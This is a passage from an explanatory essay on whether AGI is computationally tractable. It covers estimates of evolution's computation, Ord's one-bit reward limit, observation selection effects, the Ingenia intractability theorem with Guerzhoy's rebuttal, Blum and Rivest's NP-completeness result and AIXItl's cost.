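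An engineer could avoid much of this waste, but nobody knows how much computation that would save. Shulman and Bostrom say it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. With a saving of 15 orders of magnitude, repeating evolution would take less computation than training Grok 4.

Engineers also have a better way to improve a network. Under natural selection, a variation spreads or dies out depending only on how well the whole animal does. Most neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would affect the error. In a network with a million weights, testing the weights one at a time would take a million and one runs. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, measures the effect of every weight with about as much computation as three runs. POET's evolution strategies fall between natural selection and backpropagation, since they use 512 random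 variations to estimate how to change the weights.

This advantage is largest when the error is a smooth function of the network's output, as in text prediction. When a simulated animal either survives or dies, backpropagation can't use that result directly. Reinforcement learning still uses gradients, but the agent must first find some successful actions by chance.

Cotra cites AlphaStar, the DeepMind agent that mastered StarCraft II, as evidence that training can be more efficient than evolution. Its training used about 10²³ FLOP, less computation than the world's animals perform in a second. If training were as inefficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. However, AlphaStar learned only one game and began by imitating human players, which weakens the comparison.

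Language models have a similar head start. Cotra estimates that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 32 years, about 500 times fewer than xAI used to train Grok 4. But the brain begins with whatever evolution built into it, and the language model learns from text written by people with such brains, so neither has to repeat evolution's work. This may partly explain why Cotra's headline forecast, which centred on the 2050s, now looks too late. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most current forecasts of AGI range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The faster progress is weak evidence about how much computation it would take to start from nothing.

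### One bit per game

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that a reward for winning or losing carries at most one bit of information per episode, however long the episode lasts. If an agent wins with probability *p*, the average information in the result is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is one bit when the agent wins half the time, 0.08 bits when it wins 1% of the time, and about 0.00000003 bits when it wins once in a billion attempts.

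If a language model writes 10,000 tokens to solve a problem and is then trained only on whether its answer is right, it receives at most one bit of information. Training it to predict 10,000 tokens of human text, at a perplexity of 14, would provide about 3.8 bits per token, or 38,000 bits in total.

Even under this limit, a learner could collect as much information as the human genome holds in a large but tractable number of games. Cotra gives the genome's size as 750 megabytes, or six billion bits, so a learner that received a full bit from every game would need six billion games, about 140 times as many as AlphaZero played to learn chess. The main difficulty is learning a task that the agent almost never solves. If it succeeds once in a billion attempts, collecting six billion bits would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ attempts. Curricula like POET's help because they offer the agent tasks that it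 can solve some of the time.

An agent can learn from more than its reward. It can learn to predict the results of its actions, as one of the Qwen Team's agents did before it improved at command-line work. AlphaZero's 44 million chess results contained at most 70 million bits, about nine megabytes, because each game had only three possible outcomes. But AlphaZero also learned from the search probabilities for every position it trained on. The rules, the network and some random numbers determine these probabilities, but a learner with limited computing time can still learn from them, as it can from the patterns of a cellular automaton. Ord's limit therefore applies to learning from the reward, and it limits an agent's total learning only if the agent has nothing else to learn from.

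Evolution relied on a signal almost as poor. Shulman and Bostrom cite a rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. If each life had provided one bit of information, the total would be at least 10³⁰ bits, yet the human genome holds only six billion. Other species' genomes hold more, but far too little to make up the difference. Most of those lives must have duplicated information that others had already provided, which is another reason to think that a well-designed search could need much less computation.

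### Did evolution get lucky?

The estimates so far assume that simulating one planet is enough. General intelligence may evolve on most planets with life, or it may take so much luck that it evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, an example that Shulman and Bostrom use. In either case, every species that asks the question will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet, because nobody is around to ask on the others. Because of this observation selection effect, our existence shows that evolution can produce general intelligence, but perhaps not that it usually does. If success takes *N* planets on average, a simulation that starts afresh each time would take an expected *N* × 10⁴¹ FLOP.

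Ngo uses the same effect to defend the hard-paths hypothesis. Our ancestors had a combination of features that may all have mattered, including dexterous fingers, large groups, cooked meat, a long childhood and voices capable of speech. Ngo imagines giving other animals as many neurons as humans, with no extra weight or need for energy, and letting their brains evolve for a hundred million years. Ngo expects that most still wouldn't be able to do advanced mathematics, because they live alone, can't handle tools or have little use for language. This is only a thought experiment, but it suggests that a bigger simulated brain might not help much in an environment unsuited to evolving intelligence.

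Philosophers disagree about what we can infer from our own existence. Suppose a fair coin decides whether ten people or a thousand people will exist, and you find that you are one of them. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of whichever group exists, so both outcomes remain equally likely. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for the outcome with more people, so the larger group is 100 times as likely as the smaller one.

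The same disagreement applies to planets. If you started out undecided, the self-indication assumption would make easy evolution 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the extreme case, because easy evolution would produce that many more observers like us. Hardly any evidence from biology could outweigh such a large factor, which is also the main reason to distrust the assumption. It implies that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it exists. The self-sampling assumption avoids this result, but under it, the fact that we evolved is no evidence about whether evolution is easy or hard.

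### Octopuses, crows and hard steps

Shulman and Bostrom look for evidence that the selection effect can't explain. The selection effect guarantees that intelligence evolved among our own ancestors, but not that anything like it evolved elsewhere. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Since then, octopuses have evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Crows and elephants also became highly intelligent on separate branches from ours. A crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

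This suggests that getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal is not extremely hard. But evolution could still have needed great luck at two points. In a set of slides, Shulman suggests that the step from such animals to humans may be hard, or that the common ancestor may have had a brain that was unusually easy to extend. Nervous systems also appear to have evolved only once. We can't learn much from the absence of other species with human-level intelligence, because the first one to appear may prevent others from evolving.

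The timing of evolution provides a further clue. Suppose intelligence requires *n* hard steps in a fixed order, each of which would normally take longer than a planet remains habitable. The chance of completing them all by time *t* is roughly proportional to *tⁿ*. Among planets where intelligence does evolve within the habitable period *T*, the share where it has appeared by time *t* is therefore

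$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n$$

Humans appeared with about 1.1 billion of Earth's 5.5 billion habitable years left, so *t*/*T* is 0.8. With seven hard steps, 21% of such planets would have produced intelligence this early. With 100 hard steps, only about one in five billion would have. Evolution therefore probably didn't depend on hundreds of hard steps. Under the same model, it is very unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

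But we can't tell how hard each evolutionary step was from how long it took. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. If we hear only about the successes, a lock that would normally take a million years to pick will seem to have taken 20 minutes or less, like the other hard locks. A single step toward human intelligence could have been just as improbable.

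Researchers could get through hard steps in fewer attempts than nature would need by saving the simulation after each one. Suppose there were three hard steps, and each happened on one planet in 1,000. Restarting from the beginning after every failure would take a billion runs on average, or 10⁵⁰ FLOP. Restarting from the last success would take about 3,000 runs, or 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP or less. But the researchers would have to recognise each step when it happened, and it may have been hard to tell from the first neurons what they would lead to.

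## The Ingenia theorem: is learning human-like intelligence intractable?

Repeating evolution would take an enormous but fixed amount of computation. The last form of the intractability objection concerns computation that grows faster than any polynomial, and it would hold even if simulating worlds took no computation. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make this objection most explicitly in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They try to prove that nobody can create human-like or human-level AI through machine learning in a realistic amount of time. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so they don't argue that machines can't think in principle.

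### Dr. Ingenia's task

The theorem is named after a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Ingenia works under much better conditions than real engineers. The examples contain no errors, and Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. A suitable program definitely exists, and it may be quick to run.

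In the formal version, called AI-by-Learning, Ingenia gets a size limit *K* and a way of drawing examples from a distribution *D*. The task is to find a program, no longer than *K*, for an algorithm *A* that satisfies

$$\Pr_{s\sim D_n}[A(s)\in B_s]-\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}\;\ge\;\epsilon(n)$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *D* | How likely each pair of situation and behaviour is |
| *s* | A situation, written as a string of zeros and ones |
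| *n* | The length of that string; *Dₙ* is the distribution for situations of this length |
| *B* | The set of all possible behaviours, and \|*B*\| is how many there are |
| *Bₛ* | The behaviours that people might show in situation *s* |
| *A*(*s*) | The behaviour that the algorithm chooses in situation *s* |
| ε(*n*) | The margin by which the algorithm must beat chance |

Suppose there are eight possible behaviours, and people might show two of them in any given situation. A random choice is then human-like 25% of the time. If ε(*n*) is 1/*n* and situations are 100 bits long, the algorithm's choice needs to be human-like only 26% of the time. Ingenia also needs to succeed only with some probability δ(*n*). Both ε and δ may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

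Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if meeting even this very low standard is intractable, real engineers with messy data and higher ambitions must face a problem at least as hard.

### Telling a perfect program from a coin toss

The proof depends on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit. There is a size limit *k*, and exactly one of two things is true. Either an efficient program within the limit predicts *y* from *x* every time, or no program within the limit, however slow, is right with a probability above

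$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2^{\,n^{1-c}}}$$

where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *n* = 100 and *c* = 0.1, the margin over a coin toss is about 10⁻¹⁹. The problem is to find out which of the two is true.

Despite how different they are, this is NP-hard, as Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*. A fast method is therefore very unlikely to exist, even one that makes random choices and is occasionally wrong.

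Van Rooij and colleagues argue by contradiction. Suppose Ingenia has a fast learning method that solves AI-by-Learning. Anyone could then use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. With *n* = 100, and with ε and δ both equal to 1/*n*, the procedure might go like this:

1. Treat *x* as the situation and *y* as the only human-like behaviour, so that chance is 50%. Set *K* equal to *k*.
2. Run the learning method 500 times on fresh examples. If a perfect program exists, each run has at least a 1% chance of finding a program that is right at least 51% of the time. The chance that all 500 runs fail is 0.7%.
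3. Test each of the 500 resulting programs on 250,000 new examples, which is enough to tell 51% from 50%.
4. If the best program scores above 50.5%, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If no program within the limit can do noticeably better than chance, nothing the learning method produces will either, and the procedure almost certainly gives the right answer in that case too. The number of runs and tests grows only polynomially with *n*, so the procedure would be fast. Since Hirahara's result all but rules out such a procedure, Ingenia's learning method almost certainly can't exist.

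### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that if nobody can solve AI-by-Learning in a feasible amount of time, then no existing AI system can be a solution, because engineers built all of them in a feasible amount of time. They call these systems "decoys", which look human in casual tests but behave very differently under rigorous ones.

They draw the same conclusion about individual abilities such as language, reasoning and perception. They also argue that engineers couldn't build a mind piece by piece, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would be a fast way to make the whole. Some of the same researchers restated the argument in 2026, adding that the sun will die before machine learning produces AGI.

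The step from the theorem to the decoys is invalid even if the theorem is about human behaviour, because NP-hardness concerns only the worst case. For example, the program Concorde found the shortest tour through 85,900 points, although finding shortest tours is NP-hard.

Van Rooij and colleagues also say that AI will remain "wrong in exponentially many situations". That could be true of an AI that is almost always right. If each situation is described by 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible situations, so a system that got only one in a million of them wrong would still make about 10²⁴ errors.

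Language models provide a more direct test, because writing is a form of human behaviour. Guessing at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives a perplexity of 50,000. The models that Lee and colleagues trained on web text had a perplexity of about 14. They are far from perfect, but the theorem only requires beating chance by a small margin.

Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that the theorem is about how the resources needed for learning grow as situations become more complex. They accept that learning may be feasible for trivially simple situations, but expect it to take astronomical resources as situations approach human complexity. However, the theorem doesn't specify the length at which this happens. People face situations of limited length, just as Go players use a board of limited size, and a result about ever larger problems doesn't establish whether a problem of a particular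 size is feasible to solve.

### Every distribution or only ours?

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto points out a deeper problem, which is that the symbol *D* has two meanings. Van Rooij and colleagues use it for the distribution of human behaviour when they describe Ingenia's task, but in their proof it is whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, which can be any that a computer can sample efficiently. They accordingly assume, in the appendix to the proof, a learning method that works "regardless of the distribution". *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the theorem, published Guerzhoy's objection in 2026.

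If *M* stands for a fast learning method, the difference is

$$\text{Proved:}\quad\forall M\ \exists D:\ M\text{ fails on }D$$

$$\text{Needed:}\quad\forall M:\ M\text{ fails on }D_{\text{human}}$$

The proof shows that every fast method fails on some distribution, which may differ from method to method. To establish that learning human-like intelligence is intractable, it would have to show that every fast method fails on human behaviour in particular.

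Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Let *s* be a photograph and *b* its label. Every step of the proof stays the same, so it would also show that learning to label these photographs is intractable. But neural networks learned to do this in 2012. The proof would even make it intractable to learn to tell dark images from bright ones, which is a tractable task. It applies equally to these tasks because it uses no fact about human behaviour.

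The theorem could have used many facts about the examples. If they include chess games, for instance, nearly all the moves follow the rules of chess. The requirement that a computer can sample the distribution efficiently doesn't capture this structure, since it also allows strings of symbols that no person would produce.

Structure matters because real learning methods have an inductive bias. Convolutional networks learned ImageNet partly because their design suits natural images, in which nearby points tend to belong together. Averaged over all possible problems, no learning method is better than any other, but for any particular computable problem a good one exists. Guerzhoy concedes that people may never find the right bias for human-like intelligence and doesn't prove that they can, but nobody has proved it impossible.

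Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem because they gave Ingenia such favourable conditions. Guerzhoy replies that they made the task easier in some ways and harder in another. Ingenia has perfect data but must be able to learn from any distribution, which no real engineer needs to do.

One way to repair the proof would be to find something unlearnable within human behaviour. People can follow algorithms, including ones whose results are practically impossible to predict. For example, a person could encrypt a message with a one-time pad, which combines it with a secret string of random bits. No learner could predict the result without the pad, but no human observer could either, so this failure wouldn't show that the learner is less intelligent than a person. If the examples include the pad and the intermediate steps, learning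 becomes much easier. Guerzhoy also doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, since their working memory is small. For this repair to succeed, the unlearnable behaviour would also have to be worth learning.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes the related point that a claim about general intelligence has to specify which tasks matter and how much. Suppose an agent scores 99% on 999 tasks and 0% on one. If we require a good average score under every possible weighting of the tasks, the agent's guaranteed score is 0%, because one weighting counts only the task it failed. People would fail this test too, because they can't factor 300-digit numbers in their heads.

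### What makes the hard cases hard

Guerzhoy's objection does not refute the theorem as a result about arbitrary distributions. Hirahara's proof shows that even this result depends heavily on the size limit *K*.

In Hirahara's hard cases, a perfect short program, if one exists, only has to check whether an odd number of certain bits in *x* are 1. The learner needs to find out which bits count. Suppose *x* has three bits and the examples are:

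| *x* | *y* |
|---|---|
| 110 | 1 |
| 111 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 |

Changing 110 to 111 changes the answer, so the third bit counts. The third bit alone explains why the answer for 011 is 1, so the second bit doesn't count. The answer for 110 must then come from the first bit. Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations, does this quickly for thousands of bits.

Hirahara notes that finding a rule that fits the data is therefore easy. The NP-hard part is deciding whether a sufficiently short program could express the rule. Listing which bits count takes about *n* bits, and the limit on program length in the hard cases is lower than that. Van Rooij and colleagues treat *K* as the computer memory available for the program, and say that Ingenia can always buy more. In Hirahara's cases, enough extra memory to hold the list would make learning easy.

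Learning without such a limit is probably still intractable in the worst case, but the proof assumes that certain forms of cryptography are secure, which is a stronger assumption than the usual one about NP. Nobody has proved intractability here from NP-hardness. According to Hirahara, such a proof would also rule out "Heuristica", a hypothetical world in which some instances of NP problems are hard but typical ones are easy. In that world, a fast learner could exist for every distribution that a small circuit can sample. Hirahara's result comes fairly close to ruling out Heuristica but doesn't do so.

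Hard distributions also occur outside proofs. Finzi and colleagues found one when they hid part of the starting row of Rule 30. The rule is easy to run forwards but hard to run backwards, much like the functions used in cryptography. If some important part of human behaviour had this property, and its intermediate steps left no trace in the data, imitation might be intractable.

### A network with three nodes

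Theorists showed long ago that even tiny neural networks can be hard to train. Blum and Rivest, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, considered a network with *n* inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden nodes and one output node. Each node multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results, and gives one of two outputs depending on whether the total passes a threshold. Given a set of labelled examples, the problem is to decide whether any choice of weights and thresholds lets the network label them all correctly. This problem is NP-complete, meaning it is both NP-hard and in NP.

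They proved this by translating another NP-complete problem into training examples. Imagine dividing guests between two rooms so that no club has all its members in one room. With guests Ann, Bob and Cem, and two clubs, the training examples are:

| Input | What it stands for | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | Nobody | + |
| 100, 010, 001 | Ann, Bob or Cem alone | − |
| 110 | The club of Ann and Bob | + |
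| 011 | The club of Bob and Cem | + |

Each hidden node stands for a room and rejects an input if the weighted sum is below −½. The network labels an input − if either node rejects it, and + otherwise. Each guest alone is labeled −, so at least one node must reject that guest, which puts the guest in that node's room. If one node rejected both Ann and Bob, each of their weights would be below −½ and their sum below −1, so the node would also reject their club, which is labeled +. Any weights that fit the examples therefore divide the guests correctly. Here, one node can reject Bob and the other can reject Ann and Cem. Blum and Rivest added six more examples to rule out other ways of using the two nodes.

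Despite this result, companies routinely train networks with billions of weights. Modern networks use different nodes, but similar results apply to them. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) lists such results for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common modern type of node, including some for a fixed number of inputs. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) proves that training can be as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Most researchers believe that this is even harder than the problems in NP. But the proof uses a network designed to be hard to train, and it applies to finding the best possible weights, whereas engineers usually need only good ones.

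The difficulty of training also depends on the network's size. Blum and Rivest's problem requires a perfect fit with only two hidden nodes. With one hidden node for each positive example, anyone could write down weights that fit the data, because each node could recognise one example. The difficulty in the theorem therefore comes from requiring a very small network, much as the difficulty in Hirahara's result comes from requiring a short program. A network built this way would only have memorised the examples, so this doesn't explain why large networks also do well on new ones.

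Blum and Rivest gave an example in which training a variant of their network is NP-complete, but a single node can learn the same examples in polynomial time if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs. They concluded that it is important to find a suitable network and a suitable way to present the data. Their warning applied to training methods that always work. They also cited an earlier proof by Stephen Judd that getting two thirds of the examples right can be NP-complete, so accepting an approximate answer doesn't remove the worst-case difficulty.

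*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) reasonably concludes from Blum and Rivest's theorem that the existence of good weights is no general reason to expect training to find them. Researchers have to discover by experiment whether training works on a given kind of data.

### AIXI and the price of universality

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the clearest example of how much computation it takes to succeed in every environment. It is an idealized mathematical agent that learns from reward in any computable world, and by design it gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence.

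AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far. It halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, as that measure does, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. Suppose only two programs fit, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one gets four times the weight, or a probability of 80%. If going left earns 1 in the shorter program's world and 0 in the longer one's, its expected reward is 0.8. If going right earns 0.5 in the shorter program's world and 1 in the longer one's, its expected reward is 0.6, so AIXI goes left. In general, it also has to plan for everything it might observe and do later.

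No computer can run AIXI exactly, because no algorithm can compute the weighted sum over all programs. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* therefore describes a bounded version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of up to *l* bits that take at most *t* steps to choose each action. These programs are candidate policies instead of models of the world. Each one also estimates its own future reward, and AIXItl accepts it only if it can find a proof that the program never overestimates. It then follows the accepted program with the highest estimate. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* gives the time for each action as

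$$O(2^{l}\cdot t)$$

after a set-up phase in which the agent searches for proofs. The set-up time also grows exponentially, with the maximum length of a proof. The 10⁴¹ operations that Cotra attributes to evolution would be enough for AIXItl to choose one action from programs of about 136 bits, or 17 characters, if each program took a single step.

This is a much weaker obstacle than the Ingenia theorem would be if it applied to human behaviour. The formula gives the computation needed by one method, which tries every program, and doesn't show that all methods need as much. AlphaZero avoided a similarly hopeless enumeration by learning which moves to consider. AIXItl is also meant to match or beat, in any world, every program within its limits that it can prove reliable. Hutter would have preferred an agent that does this in about *t* steps, but notes that one may not exist. An agent that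 has to succeed only in worlds like ours doesn't need a guarantee that covers every world.

### Agents that learn from reward

The Ingenia theorem is about imitation, so it doesn't directly apply to agents trained by reward in artificial worlds. AlphaZero never saw a human game, and nobody judged it by how closely its moves matched a person's. An agent can match or surpass people without behaving like them. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, solved the levels of ARC-AGI-3 with about half as many actions as the median person. Van Rooij and colleagues, however, treat human-like and human-level AI together.

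The proof can still be adapted to reinforcement learning, using worlds in which the agent sees a string *x*, answers 0 or 1, and gets a reward of 1 if its answer equals *y*. If a fast training method could find a rewarding policy of limited size in every such world where a perfect one exists, it would solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Reinforcement learning is therefore no easier than imitation in the worst case.

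But people who train agents in artificial worlds can choose the worlds. The selection rules in POET, XLand and Kinetix discard tasks on which the agent makes no progress, so they would discard the worlds in this proof. The designers need only one sequence of learnable worlds that leads to general intelligence. The theorem has no bearing on Ngo's question about easy and hard paths, which is whether such sequences are common.

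Evolution found at least one such path. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) uses this to question the assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution (P ≠ NP). If P ≠ NP makes it intractable for any physical process to produce beings with human-level language, then our existence must be an exponentially unlikely accident, and Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP. That drastic step seems unnecessary, because Guerzhoy's objection to the Ingenia theorem applies here too. A problem can be intractable in general even though the one case evolution had to solve was manageable. We also can't rule out that evolution was extraordinarily lucky, since we could only observe a world in which it had produced observers (the observation selection effect).

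An agent trained only in artificial worlds would still have to learn about people before it could work with them. It would then face something like Ingenia's problem, but only for the behaviour of actual people and only as far as its work required. It could also ask them questions, which Ingenia can't do.
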